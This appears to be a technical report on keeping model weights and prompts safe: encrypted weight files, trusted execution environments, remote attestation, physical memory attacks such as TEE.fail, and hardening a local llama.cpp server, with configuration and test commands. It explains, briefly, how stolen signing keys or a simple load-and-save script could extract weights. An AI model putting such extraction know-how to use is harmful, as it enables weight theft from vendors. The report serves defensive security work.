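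RAND defines five security levels by the attackers each should stop. SL1 should stop amateurs, and SL2 should stop professionals making opportunistic attempts. SL3 should stop criminal syndicates and insiders, such as disgruntled employees. SL4 should stop most operations by leading state-sponsored groups, and SL5 should stop the top-priority operations of the most capable states. RAND considered SL5 unachievable in 2024.

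RAND's security level 3 (SL3) addresses insiders like the employee who leaked Miqu. At that level, RAND recommends giving few people access to the weights and requiring them to use software that makes the weights hard to copy. A vendor can do both in its own data centre, but on a customer's server, the customer decides who has access and can replace the software.

### Encrypting the model file

A vendor can encrypt the model file itself and keep control of the key. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *CryptoTensors*, describe an extension of the safetensors format that does this. CryptoTensors leaves the file's header readable and encrypts each tensor, or block of numbers, with its own random key. It then encrypts, or "wraps", that key with a master key:

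tensor + tensor key → encrypted tensor and tag

tensor key + master key → wrapped tensor key and tag

CryptoTensors encrypts tensors with AES-GCM, which, unlike the mode Linux normally uses for disks, produces a tag that reveals any change to the encrypted data. It stores the tags and wrapped keys in the file's header, so every encrypted tensor keeps its original length and position. A program that doesn't support the encryption can still open the file, but it reads meaningless numbers. The extra information takes up about 0.25 KB per tensor, or 178 KB for a model of about 61 GiB.

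Anyone with the file can read the header, which lists the names, shapes and number formats of the tensors. These reveal much of the model's architecture. That hardly matters for a fine-tuned version of a public model, whose architecture is already known, but it matters more for a model that a company designed itself, since RAND lists the architecture among the few things a thief needs.

The file can tell the program to get the master key from a local file, a web address or a key broker. A key broker is a server that releases keys only under certain conditions, which the vendor writes into the header as policies. With a broker, loading works like this:

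1. The program checks a digital signature on the header, to make sure that nobody has changed the policies or wrapped keys.
2. It checks the local policy, which might require a particular device.
3. It sends the header and information about the machine to the broker.
4. The broker checks the signature and its own policy. If both are acceptable, it returns the master key.
5. The program unwraps each tensor's key and decrypts the tensor when it first needs it.

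A vendor could use the policies to enforce a licence, for example by refusing to release the key after a contract ends.

These checks differ in strength. The header also contains the location of the key for checking its signature, so an attacker who rewrites the header could point to their own key. The program therefore needs an independent reason to trust that key, such as a certificate from the vendor. The local policy is weaker still, because the customer can modify the program to skip it. The customer can't modify a broker on the vendor's premises, but can send it false information about the machine.

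Zhu and colleagues assume that an attacker has the file but not the keys, and that the broker is trustworthy. They leave the details of working with a remote broker to future work. Their format should protect a file that someone intercepts on its way to the customer, or that a former customer keeps without the key.

### What the encryption costs at startup

Zhu and colleagues measured how long six Qwen3 models took to load in vLLM:

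| Model | Accelerator memory used | Ordinary safetensors | CryptoTensors | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1.2 GiB | 0.3 s | 2.1 s | 6 times |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 3.3 GiB | 0.5 s | 5.7 s | 10 times |
| Qwen3-4B | 7.6 GiB | 1.1 s | 11.9 s | 11 times |
| Qwen3-8B | 15.3 GiB | 1.7 s | 27.1 s | 16 times |
| Qwen3-14B | 27.8 GiB | 3.1 s | 61.9 s | 20 times |
| Qwen3-32B | 61.6 GiB | 7.6 s | 111.9 s | 15 times |

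The paper's text gives an average slowdown of about eight times, but these figures average 13 times. The largest model is about the size of gpt-oss-120b's 59 GiB file, so a local server like the one Senges describes might need nearly two minutes to load an encrypted model of that size.

The slowdown would probably look smaller on a server that has just restarted. The test machine stored its models on a hard disk, which would need about four minutes to read the largest one. That model loaded in 7.6 seconds from ordinary safetensors, so the operating system must already have had the file in memory. After a restart, reading the disk would take up much of the loading time with or without encryption.

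Decryption accounts for little of the added time. When Zhu and colleagues timed a tensor of about 300 MiB, decryption took 0.055 of the 0.41 seconds, and almost all the rest went to copying the data and passing it to Python. At that decryption speed, the largest model would take about 12 seconds to decrypt, so a better program could avoid most of the delay.

Memory use depends on how a program loads the model. When Zhu and colleagues read every tensor of Qwen3-32B through PyTorch, peak memory rose from about 60 to 181 GiB, because the library held several copies of the data. In vLLM, the increase was less than 1%, probably because it loads the model in pieces and releases each piece after copying it to the accelerator. Once the model was running, encryption made no noticeable difference to speed. Qwen3-32B generated 42.9 tokens per second with encryption and 43.1 without it.

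A vendor can also encrypt only some of the tensors. Encrypting a random 10% of those in Qwen3-8B made saving the file only about 5% slower. Partial encryption makes sense if the vendor has changed a few parts of a public model and encrypts exactly those. It is riskier for an entirely proprietary model, because a thief gets the other 90% and might be able to retrain the missing parts. Zhu and colleagues measured speed and memory use but didn't test whether such retraining would work.

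### Decrypted weights in the customer's memory

CryptoTensors decrypts each tensor once and keeps the result in ordinary memory. An administrator can read that memory with a debugger, and the decrypted weights can also end up in swap or a core dump.

The administrator may not need a debugger. The library's function for saving a model writes an ordinary safetensors file unless the caller supplies encryption settings. On a machine allowed to receive the key, a short Python script could therefore load the encrypted model and save an unencrypted copy. With a little programming knowledge, the employee who leaked Miqu could have done this in a few extra minutes.

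Homomorphic encryption could let a server compute with encrypted weights without ever decrypting them, but it is far too slow. Zhu and colleagues cite a system that took several minutes for one pass through a model of about 100 million parameters. gpt-oss-120b has more than a thousand times as many parameters and needs a pass for each new token. For now, the server has to decrypt the weights somewhere, and the vendor's best option is to keep the administrator out of that part of the machine.

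### Proving which program will receive the key

A trusted execution environment is designed to keep the administrator out. The processor blocks access to the program's memory, even for the operating system, and turns off the debugging features that could reveal it. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by the AI security company Pattern Labs and Claude's developer, Anthropic, sets out a general design for running AI models this way, including on customers' premises.

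The vendor still has to know which program is running inside before it sends the key, or the customer could run one that simply saves the weights. Remote attestation provides this proof:

1. The customer's server starts the program in the trusted execution environment and gives it the encrypted weights.
2. The program creates a temporary pair of keys, one public and one private.
3. The hardware signs a statement containing the program's hash and the temporary public key.
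4. The server forwards the statement to the vendor's key service.
5. The key service checks the signature and compares the hash with a list of approved programs. If both are correct, it encrypts the weights' key with the temporary public key and sends it back.
6. The program decrypts that key with its private key, then decrypts the weights.

The customer's server carries all the messages but can't read the key that decrypts the weights. The signed statement must include the temporary public key. Otherwise, the customer could forward a genuine statement with their own public key and obtain the key to the weights.

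This works much like measured boot with a TPM, except that the vendor checks the result remotely. It has a similar limit, because attestation proves which program is running but not that the program is safe. If a vendor had approved an Ollama version with the Bleeding Llama flaw, that version would have passed attestation. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore recommend a small program with few outside components. The vendor also has to remove old versions from its approved list when someone finds a flaw in them. Otherwise a customer could run an old version, obtain the key and exploit the flaw.

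If the customer controls the key service, they can change its rules and decrypt the weights. Running it on the vendor's machine solves this, but then the AI server needs a connection to the vendor whenever it loads the model. After a power cut, the server may unlock its disk automatically but be unable to load the model because the vendor's key service is down.

The key service can instead run inside the trusted execution environment, so that the key never leaves it. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, RAND's two highest levels effectively require this. But some of these environments have no permanent storage of their own, so the key would be lost whenever the program stopped, which makes them poorly suited to an office server that has to recover from power cuts.

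### Extending the protection to the GPU

The weights have to travel from the main processor to the GPU, and an administrator could try to read them on the way or in the GPU's memory. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two solutions. If the GPU has built-in support for it, the processor encrypts the data before sending it. With other GPUs, the system can let only the protected program use the GPU, but the data travels unencrypted and some attacks remain possible.

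Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* (2025) describes a design with built-in GPU support that Red Hat is developing with the open-source project Tinfoil. The vendor packages the weights in a container image, the standard format for distributing server software, and encrypts it. After successful attestation, the protected program receives the image and its key and decrypts the weights in protected processor memory. It encrypts them again before sending them to the GPU, which decrypts them into a region of its own memory. Hardware firewalls block the operating system and administrators from that region. The design requires hardware that supports it, such as NVIDIA's Hopper or Blackwell GPUs.

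Red Hat calls this exploratory work and doesn't promise a supported product, and its announcement gives no figures for the slowdown. Phala Network, which sells confidential AI computing, published measurements of NVIDIA's H100 in 2024. The slowdown was below 7% for most requests and close to zero for larger models and longer texts. Most of it came from moving encrypted data between the processor and the GPU. Phala has an interest in reporting a low figure, but the explanation is plausible, since a model already on the GPU needs little further data from the processor.

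A model too large for one GPU has to run on several that constantly exchange data, so the connections between them need protection too. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design doesn't cover these connections. gpt-oss-120b fits on a single large GPU, but many of the proprietary models that vendors most want to protect probably don't.

### What the customer gives up

The lawyer's contract also has to enter the trusted execution environment, where the firm's administrators can't see what the vendor's program does with it. The firm can block the server's other outgoing connections, but it has to allow the encrypted one to the vendor's key service. A malicious program could send prompts out over that connection.

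Pattern Labs and Anthropic address this by letting everyone involved inspect the program's source code. The code doesn't need to be secret, because the weights arrive separately. The firm also has to confirm that the running program came from that code. With a reproducible build, the vendor and the firm can each compile the code and should get an identical file. The firm can then check the attestation against the hash of its own copy. Few law firms could do this themselves, so most would have to pay an auditor or rely on one that the vendor chose.

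If the firm verifies the program, the hardware can also protect the firm's prompts from its own administrators, provided the lawyer's computer encrypts each prompt so that only the protected program can read it. A normal web chat page removes this protection because it handles the text outside the protected environment and usually saves a history there.

None of this hardware prevents a customer from asking the model a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers, a technique called distillation. RAND recommends limiting the number of requests per login and watching for suspicious ones. A vendor can easily do both for a cloud service. On a customer's server, it would have to build the limit into the protected program and read the customer's prompts to spot suspicious requests.

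### Physical attacks on encrypted memory

Attestation works only if the signing key stays secret. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published TEE.fail, an attack that recovered such keys from Intel servers using less than $1,000 of equipment. They placed a probe between a memory module and the motherboard to record the encrypted data passing through it.

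The attack exploits the way these processors encrypt memory. Writing the same value to the same address always produces the same encrypted value:

encrypted value = E(memory key, address, value)

An observer can see when the value repeats, even without being able to read it. The researchers could work out the signing key by recording these repetitions while the processor was making a signature. AMD's processors had the same weakness, and on those the researchers recovered keys from programs inside the protected environment.

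A customer with a stolen signing key can run their own program on unprotected hardware, sign a statement that it is the approved program, and get the weights' key from the vendor. They then don't have to capture 59 GiB of weights from the memory wires. TEE.fail showed that a stolen key also undermines NVIDIA's GPU protection, since an attacker can make an unprotected AI program appear to be running in a protected environment.

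Two other attacks from the autumn of 2025 worked on servers with older DDR4 memory. WireTap also recovered a signing key by watching encrypted data. Battering RAM used a roughly $50 device to secretly redirect memory accesses, which let the attackers read or alter protected data.

Intel and AMD replied that these products aren't designed to withstand attacks on the memory wiring, and AMD said it planned no fix for TEE.fail. That position is reasonable for a large cloud data centre, where guards and cameras make it hard to attach a probe. It doesn't help a vendor whose model is in a customer's server room, because the customer can open the server at any time.

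A software update can't change how a processor encrypts its memory. A thorough fix would need hardware that produces a different encrypted value at every write and detects when someone puts back old data. Intel's first processors with protected memory did this, but only for about 128 MB, far too little for a large model.

A vendor can release decryption keys only to machines it has registered, so that a signing key stolen from another server is useless. A customer could still attack the registered machine itself, so the vendor might also require a sealed case, regular inspections and contractual penalties. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that customers can keep the encrypted weights in case they obtain the key later, so a vendor should use a different key for each customer and change it with each new model version.

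Trusted execution environments are still worth using where the vendor mainly fears careless or disloyal employees. An employee with an ordinary administrator's account could no longer copy the weights to a USB stick. They would have to open the server, install a probe and carry out an attack that currently takes specialist knowledge. But the processors these researchers tested don't meet the standard for SL4, at which RAND expects hardware to resist physical attacks, according to Pattern Labs and Anthropic.

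### OpenAI's o3 at Los Alamos

A vendor can also trust the customer. In late August, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that its Venado supercomputer was running o3, then OpenAI's latest reasoning model, on a classified network. The three US nuclear weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, share the machine and planned to use it for research on plutonium ageing, among other things.

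Keating (2026) reported on how the weights got there in the Vox article *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*. According to a passage quoted in *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*, an OpenAI representative arrived in May 2025 with armed security and the weights in locked metal briefcases. Keating dates Venado's move to the secure network to August, so o3 may first have run on a less restricted network. The laboratory says only that the move happened earlier that year.

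The briefcases and guards protected the weights during the journey. After that, OpenAI seems to depend mostly on the laboratory's security. The announcement doesn't mention attestation or a trusted execution environment, though a laboratory might not publish such details. If the network has no outside connection, the supercomputer couldn't contact a key service at OpenAI.

There are good reasons to trust Los Alamos as a host. As a nuclear weapons laboratory, it already has armed guards, staff with security clearances and long experience of protecting secrets from foreign governments. RAND's SL5 also requires an isolated network and protection equal to that for top-secret information, and Los Alamos does not necessarily meet every requirement of that level. A dishonest administrator there could probably still copy the weights, but would risk their career and criminal prosecution.

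A law firm can't offer a vendor anything similar. If it wants a proprietary model on its own premises, it should expect encrypted weights, a connection to the vendor's key service and restrictions on who may open the server. It should also ask what happens to the model if the vendor goes out of business and the key service shuts down. An open-weight model such as gpt-oss-120b avoids these restrictions and the dependence on a vendor's key service.

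## A hardened on-premise server and what its configuration leaves open

A firm that chooses an open-weight model does not depend on a vendor, but it has to secure its own server. In March 2026, Senges published the commands used to set up Synacktiv's server, which runs gpt-oss-120b on llama.cpp with one 96 GB GPU that cost about €9,000. The server is on an isolated network and is meant to store nothing about its users. It has no document index, fine-tuning or agents.

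The article describes the set-up in enough detail to check it line by line. The controls on who can reach the running model are strong, but the article includes very little about what the server writes to disk.

### Keeping out other accounts and the network

llama.cpp runs for a service account called container01, which has a locked password and no login shell. Nobody can log in as container01, and no editor plugin or other everyday program runs under it. This keeps out the programs that could otherwise open llama.cpp's files because they share its account.

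The account starts llama.cpp in a container, which gives a program its own restricted view of files, processes and networks but shares the host's kernel. The container is "rootless", meaning an ordinary account starts it, so even the container's root user has no administrator rights on the host.

Senges also changes the account number that llama.cpp runs under. Linux identifies accounts by number, and container01 has 1,001 additional numbers reserved for it, from 100000 to 101000. llama.cpp runs as user 1000 inside the container, which the host treats as user 101000. An attacker who takes over llama.cpp and escapes from the container would be user 101000, which owns almost nothing on the machine and can't act as container01. They could still read the prompts in llama.cpp's memory.

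The container has no network access, so an attacker who controls llama.cpp has no direct way to send prompts elsewhere. Programs connect to llama.cpp through a Unix socket, a special file for exchanging data between programs on the same machine. Linux lets an account connect only if it has permission on that file.

The published commands probably need a small correction. They give nginx's group access to the socket's directory, but the socket itself would belong to llama.cpp's group, so Linux would refuse nginx's connection. Setting the directory's setgid bit fixes this, because new files then inherit the directory's group.

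nginx, a widely used web server, acts as the proxy between users and llama.cpp. It passes on only 11 listed requests, such as loading the chat page or asking for an answer, and refuses everything else. Another user of the service therefore can't save or restore conversations, the route by which one llama.cpp client opened another's. Saving is off in any case. The list also excludes `/slots`, the debugging page on which UpGuard read strangers' prompts, and `--no-slots` turns it off in llama.cpp too.

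nginx accepts connections only from the server itself. Staff reach it through an encrypted SSH tunnel that passes through a gateway machine, so an outsider without an SSH login can't send a prompt. But this also means that every employee who uses the model has an account on the server, unless the operator restricts those accounts to the tunnel.

The container can read the weights but not change them, which prevents a compromised llama.cpp from tampering with the model or hiding copied prompts in its directory, as the Ollama flaw allowed. As a last layer, Senges uses AppArmor, a part of the Linux kernel that limits a program to listed files and privileges and logs any attempt to go further. The sample rules stop llama.cpp from loading kernel modules or using administrator privileges to inspect other programs. These rules are only a fragment, and the final walkthrough includes neither AppArmor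 nor nginx, so an operator who copies it has to add both.

A virtual machine with its own GPU would isolate llama.cpp from the host better than a container does, but Senges rejected this option as slower and harder to run and update. A container is a reasonable choice for one small service on an isolated network, though a flaw in the shared kernel or GPU driver could still let an attacker escape to the host.

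### GPU device files and the switch to Vulkan

Programs use a GPU through device files such as `/dev/nvidia0`, which every account on the server can open by default. The driver checks each request, so opening these files doesn't let every account read the GPU's memory, but it does let any account try to exploit a flaw in the driver. Senges removes access for ordinary accounts and grants it only to user 101000. On a server with several GPUs, each team's container can then open only the device file for its own GPU.

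The file `/dev/nvidia-uvm` is harder to restrict. It manages memory for all the GPUs, and CUDA, NVIDIA's usual software for running models, can't start without it. If two teams share a server, both containers need access to the file, and an exploit in one could reach the other team's conversations. Senges avoids the file by running llama.cpp on Vulkan, a graphics and computing standard that many manufacturers support.

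The cost is small:

| Task | CUDA, tokens per second | Vulkan, tokens per second | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading 2,048 tokens | 8,705 | 7,976 | 8.4% |
| Reading 8,192 tokens | 8,980 | 8,205 | 8.6% |
| Reading 32,768 tokens | 8,275 | 7,643 | 7.6% |
| Reading 131,072 tokens | 5,514 | 5,404 | 2.0% |
| Generating 128 tokens | 217.7 | 217.4 | 0.2% |

The article gives slightly higher percentages, up to 9.45%, because it expresses the difference as CUDA's lead over Vulkan. At these speeds, the lawyer's 10,000-token contract takes about 1.2 seconds to read with Vulkan instead of 1.1 with CUDA, and the summary appears just as fast. The figures come from one GPU and one version of llama.cpp, so the gap may be larger on other hardware.

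Without CUDA, the operator also doesn't have to worry about CUDA's dumps of GPU memory. Senges blacklists the unwanted driver module, but a blacklist entry only stops Linux from loading a module automatically. A command that names the module can still load it. An `install` rule is stricter because it runs a harmless program instead of loading the module.

Programs use the remaining shared file, `/dev/nvidiactl`, to list the GPUs and open sessions on them. According to Senges, opening this file doesn't let a program bypass the permissions on another team's GPU.

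### Prompts in the proxy's temporary files

The proxy may write prompts to disk even though the server is meant not to store them. nginx collects a whole request before passing it on. nginx developer Dounin (2022) explains in *Tuning client request buffering in ngx_http_proxy_module* that if the request is too big for a memory buffer, nginx writes it to a temporary file. An older edition of nginx's *ngx_http_core_module* documentation gives the buffer's default size as 8 KB on ordinary servers, or about 1,400 words of English. The lawyer's contract is five times that size. A chat of short questions also soon reaches the limit, because each new request includes the earlier conversation.

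An administrator won't see these files because nginx deletes each file's name as soon as it opens the file, then keeps using the contents until the request ends. Dounin recommends this arrangement because it leaves no files behind if nginx crashes, but deletion doesn't erase the text from a solid-state drive.

Many prompts are never written to the drive. By default, Linux can hold new file contents in memory for about 30 seconds before writing them, and it discards them if the file is deleted first. A 10,000-token contract and a 500-token summary take under 4 seconds in total. A 126,000-token bundle of documents takes about 23 seconds to read, and a 2,000-token answer takes at least 9 more, which is long enough for Linux to write the prompt to the drive. A shorter request can also take that long if it has to wait while other users occupy all four of the server's conversation slots. The largest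 bundles of client documents are therefore the most likely to be written to the drive.

With request buffering turned off, nginx can still write requests to disk. In a reply on nginx's issue tracker, Dounin lists cases where this happens, including when the client sends the request in chunks and nginx connects to the program behind it over HTTP 1.0. HTTP 1.0 was the default for these connections until version 1.29.7, according to nginx's *Module ngx_http_proxy_module*, and Debian 13 includes an older version. Making the memory buffer as large as the biggest request nginx accepts is more reliable than turning off buffering.

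Answers can reach the disk too. By default, nginx buffers each answer and can save part of it to a file if it doesn't fit in memory, for example when a laptop's connection stalls while the model is answering. Turning off response buffering prevents this and makes words appear on the user's screen sooner.

nginx's ordinary request log is much less revealing. The default format in nginx's *ngx http log module* records the caller's address, user name, time, type of request and result, but not the request's contents. On this server it isn't much use as an access record either. Everyone arrives through an SSH tunnel that ends on the server, so every entry has the same address, 127.0.0.1, and no name.

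The conversations may also be on the staff's laptops, because llama.cpp's built-in chat page keeps its history in the user's browser. The laptops therefore need disk encryption too, as they do with Chatbox.

### Other gaps in the published settings

Senges starts from "Debian 13 with proper hardening" but doesn't describe the hardening. A firm that copies the commands gets no disk encryption and no settings for swap or crash dumps, though Synacktiv may well encrypt its own disks.

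The firm has to choose disk encryption when it installs Debian. Debian 13's version of systemd is too old for the newer check against swapped disks, and its default startup tools don't support systemd's way of unlocking with a TPM. The simplest option is to enter a passphrase over a remote console, but the firm could also use Clevis with a Tang server on the same isolated network.

Turning off swap suits this machine because it is unlikely to run short of memory. It has 128 GB of system RAM, keeps the model on the GPU and does no other work.

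An operator who follows instructions written for Fedora and edits only systemd's *coredump.conf* may not change how a Debian server handles crash dumps. The file applies only if the kernel passes dumps to systemd's handler, which Debian doesn't install by default. According to *Disable core dumps in Linux*, a set of personal notes on hyperreal.coffee, a Debian server writes dumps to a plain file called `core` by default. Sending all dumps to `/bin/false`, a program that does nothing, keeps them from being saved with or without the handler.

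The container can also leave files behind. By default, Podman, the program that runs the container, lets it write anywhere in its own file system, and here those files are stored on the host's disk under container01. Anything llama.cpp prints also goes to the system journal, which is the default for Debian 13 in Podman's *log-driver.md*. llama.cpp normally prints timings and token counts, but if an operator turns on detailed logging to investigate a fault, prompts could be written to the journal too.

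Every account on the server can read the weights directory, including the accounts of employees who use the SSH tunnel. This is harmless for gpt-oss-120b. If the firm later adds a version fine-tuned on client letters and keeps the same permissions, any employee with a working shell could copy it to a laptop.

### Settings to add

The lines below combine the manuals cited here with the measures from earlier sections, and none come from Senges. They assume an encrypted disk and the names and numbers in Senges's walkthrough. An operator should try them on a spare machine first.

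The first group changes the container and nginx:

```
# /etc/containers/systemd/users/10000/llama-cpp.container.d/disk.conf
[Container]
# No files written inside the container; /tmp and /run stay in memory
ReadOnly=true
# Nothing from llama.cpp in the journal; use journald when debugging
LogDriver=none
# No crash dumps from llama.cpp
Ulimit=core=0:0
[Service]
# Keeps llama.cpp out of swap if someone turns swap on again
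MemorySwapMax=0

# /etc/systemd/system/nginx.service.d/disk.conf
[Service]
MemorySwapMax=0
LimitCORE=0

# Inside nginx's "server" block
# The largest request accepted always fits in memory
client_max_body_size    2m;
client_body_buffer_size 2m;
# Answers go straight to the user
proxy_buffering         off;
# A personal login, so that the request log contains names
auth_basic              "Local model";
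auth_basic_user_file    /etc/nginx/model-users;
```

The 2 MB limit leaves plenty of room, since a prompt that fills the model's context is about 0.5 MB of English text. The swap limit applies to this container because Podman by default keeps a container started this way inside its service's control group.

With `LogDriver=none`, a failed start leaves no explanation. An administrator then has to switch the log back on and try again.

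The second group covers the rest of the machine:

```
# /etc/sysctl.d/99-no-dumps.conf
kernel.core_pattern=|/bin/false

# /etc/modprobe.d/no-uvm.conf
install nvidia_uvm /bin/false

# /etc/ssh/sshd_config.d/model-users.conf
# Staff can open the tunnel to nginx but get no shell
Match Group model-users
    AllowTcpForwarding local
    PermitOpen 127.0.0.1:80
    AllowStreamLocalForwarding no
    PermitTTY no
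    ForceCommand /usr/sbin/nologin

# Commands to run once, as root
# Also remove any swap line from /etc/fstab
swapoff -a
# Let nginx reach and use the socket
setfacl -m u:www-data:x /var/lib/containers/container01
chmod g+s /var/lib/containers/container01/socks
# Private weights only: readable by root and llama.cpp
chmod 700 /var/lib/models
chmod 600 /var/lib/models/*.gguf
setfacl -m u:101000:rx /var/lib/models
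setfacl -m u:101000:r /var/lib/models/*.gguf
```

Members of the `model-users` group can still use their tunnel because the command Senges gives them doesn't request a shell. Administrators who join that group will lock themselves out. The server needs a restart after the configuration change.

### Testing the server with a planted string

A canary can show whether prompts still reach the disk. The test prompt has to be long, or it will miss the temporary files:

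1. On a laptop, create a random string and save it in a file called `canary`. Insert the string every few hundred words into about 400 kB of harmless text.
2. Copy the small file to `/dev/shm/canary` on the server, a directory that exists only in memory. Don't type the string into a command there, because the system logs commands run through sudo and the search would find its own traces.
3. Send the long text through the chat page and ask for a detailed answer of several thousand words.
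4. When the answer is complete, run `sync` as root, so that Linux writes out anything it still has to save.
5. Search the existing files with `grep -rlF -f /dev/shm/canary /etc /home /root /tmp /var`, and the journal with `journalctl | grep -cFf /dev/shm/canary`.
6. Search the whole disk, including deleted files, with `strings -n 12 < /dev/mapper/<volume> | grep -cFf /dev/shm/canary`.

Step 6 has to search the unlocked volume under `/dev/mapper`, where leftover text is readable, and can take hours on a large disk. The same search of the physical drive, such as `/dev/nvme0n1`, should find nothing, regardless of what nginx has written. If that search finds the string, part of the drive is unencrypted.

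An administrator should run the test once with nginx's original settings and once with the new ones, using a different string each time. If the first run finds nothing, the answer probably finished too soon or the search is faulty, so a clean second run proves little. A quicker check is to set nginx's error log level to `warn`, which makes nginx log a warning each time it saves a request to a temporary file.

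The other settings need only a command or two, run as root:

| Setting | Test | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| Disk encryption | `lsblk -o NAME,TYPE,MOUNTPOINTS` | `/`, `/var` and `/home` are on a device of type `crypt` or inside one |
| No swap | `swapon --show` after a restart | No output |
| llama.cpp out of swap | `grep VmSwap /proc/$(pgrep -o llama-server)/status` | 0 kB |
| No crash dumps | Send an invented prompt, run `kill -SEGV $(pgrep -o llama-server)`, then `find / -name 'core*' -type f -size +10M -mmin -5` | No new file, and llama.cpp restarts |
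| Request list | `curl -i http://127.0.0.1/slots` | Error 403 |
| Named access records | Send a prompt, then read `/var/log/nginx/access.log` | The user's name and no prompt text |
| No shell for staff | `ssh` to the server as an employee, without the tunnel options | The connection closes |
| GPU files | `getfacl /dev/nvidia0` | `other::---` |
| AppArmor | `cat /proc/$(pgrep -o llama-server)/attr/current` | A profile name and `(enforce)` |
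| Private weights | `sudo -u nobody head -c 4 /var/lib/models/<file>` | "Permission denied" |

An upgrade can accidentally restore a swap partition or replace nginx's configuration, so the quick tests are worth repeating after each one. Upgrades are less frequent on the isolated network because someone has to bring in every new version of llama.cpp. Senges turns automatic updates off and recommends an internal registry for production. Researchers found many flaws in llama.cpp in 2026, so the firm should schedule regular updates.

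### What an administrator can still read

None of these controls stops an administrator, who can unload the AppArmor profile, copy the weights or read llama.cpp's memory. The easiest way to read conversations is to add one word to nginx's log format, which would record everyone's prompts. nginx can log a request's contents if the request is in memory, and with the larger buffer every request now fits there.

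Without a trusted execution environment, the firm can't keep such a person out, but it can reduce how many people have these powers and make it likely that someone would notice misuse.

Most routine work doesn't need full administrator rights. The person who restarts a stuck service can have a sudo rule for that one command. Changes to nginx or the container can go through a shared repository, where a second person approves them before a deployment tool applies them. Senges already suggests automating the installation, which makes this easier. One or two people keep full access for emergencies, each under their own name.

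Linux's audit system can record what those people do. Like the earlier settings, these rules are an addition to Senges's design:

```
# /etc/audit/rules.d/99-model.rules
# Every command a logged-in person runs as root
-a always,exit -F arch=b64 -S execve -F euid=0 -F auid>=1000 -F auid!=unset -k root-command
# Any change to nginx or the container
-w /etc/nginx/ -p wa -k model-config
-w /etc/containers/systemd/ -p wa -k model-config
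# No changes to these rules until the next restart
-e 2
```

The `auid` is the user ID of the account someone first logged in with. It stays the same after they switch to root, so the record identifies the person. To test the rules, an administrator can run any command through sudo and look for it with `ausearch -k root-command`. The records contain commands and file names, but normally not prompts.

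An administrator can delete these records or restart the server without the rules. The server should therefore send each record immediately to another machine on the isolated network, where the people who run the AI server must have no account. Administrators can still stop the server from sending records, but someone who checks the other machine would see a gap. If nobody reads the records, they help only after a leak is discovered.

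In a small office, one person often runs all the systems. In that case, an outside IT provider or a partner in the firm could hold the only login to the log machine and compare the recorded commands with the work they expected that month.
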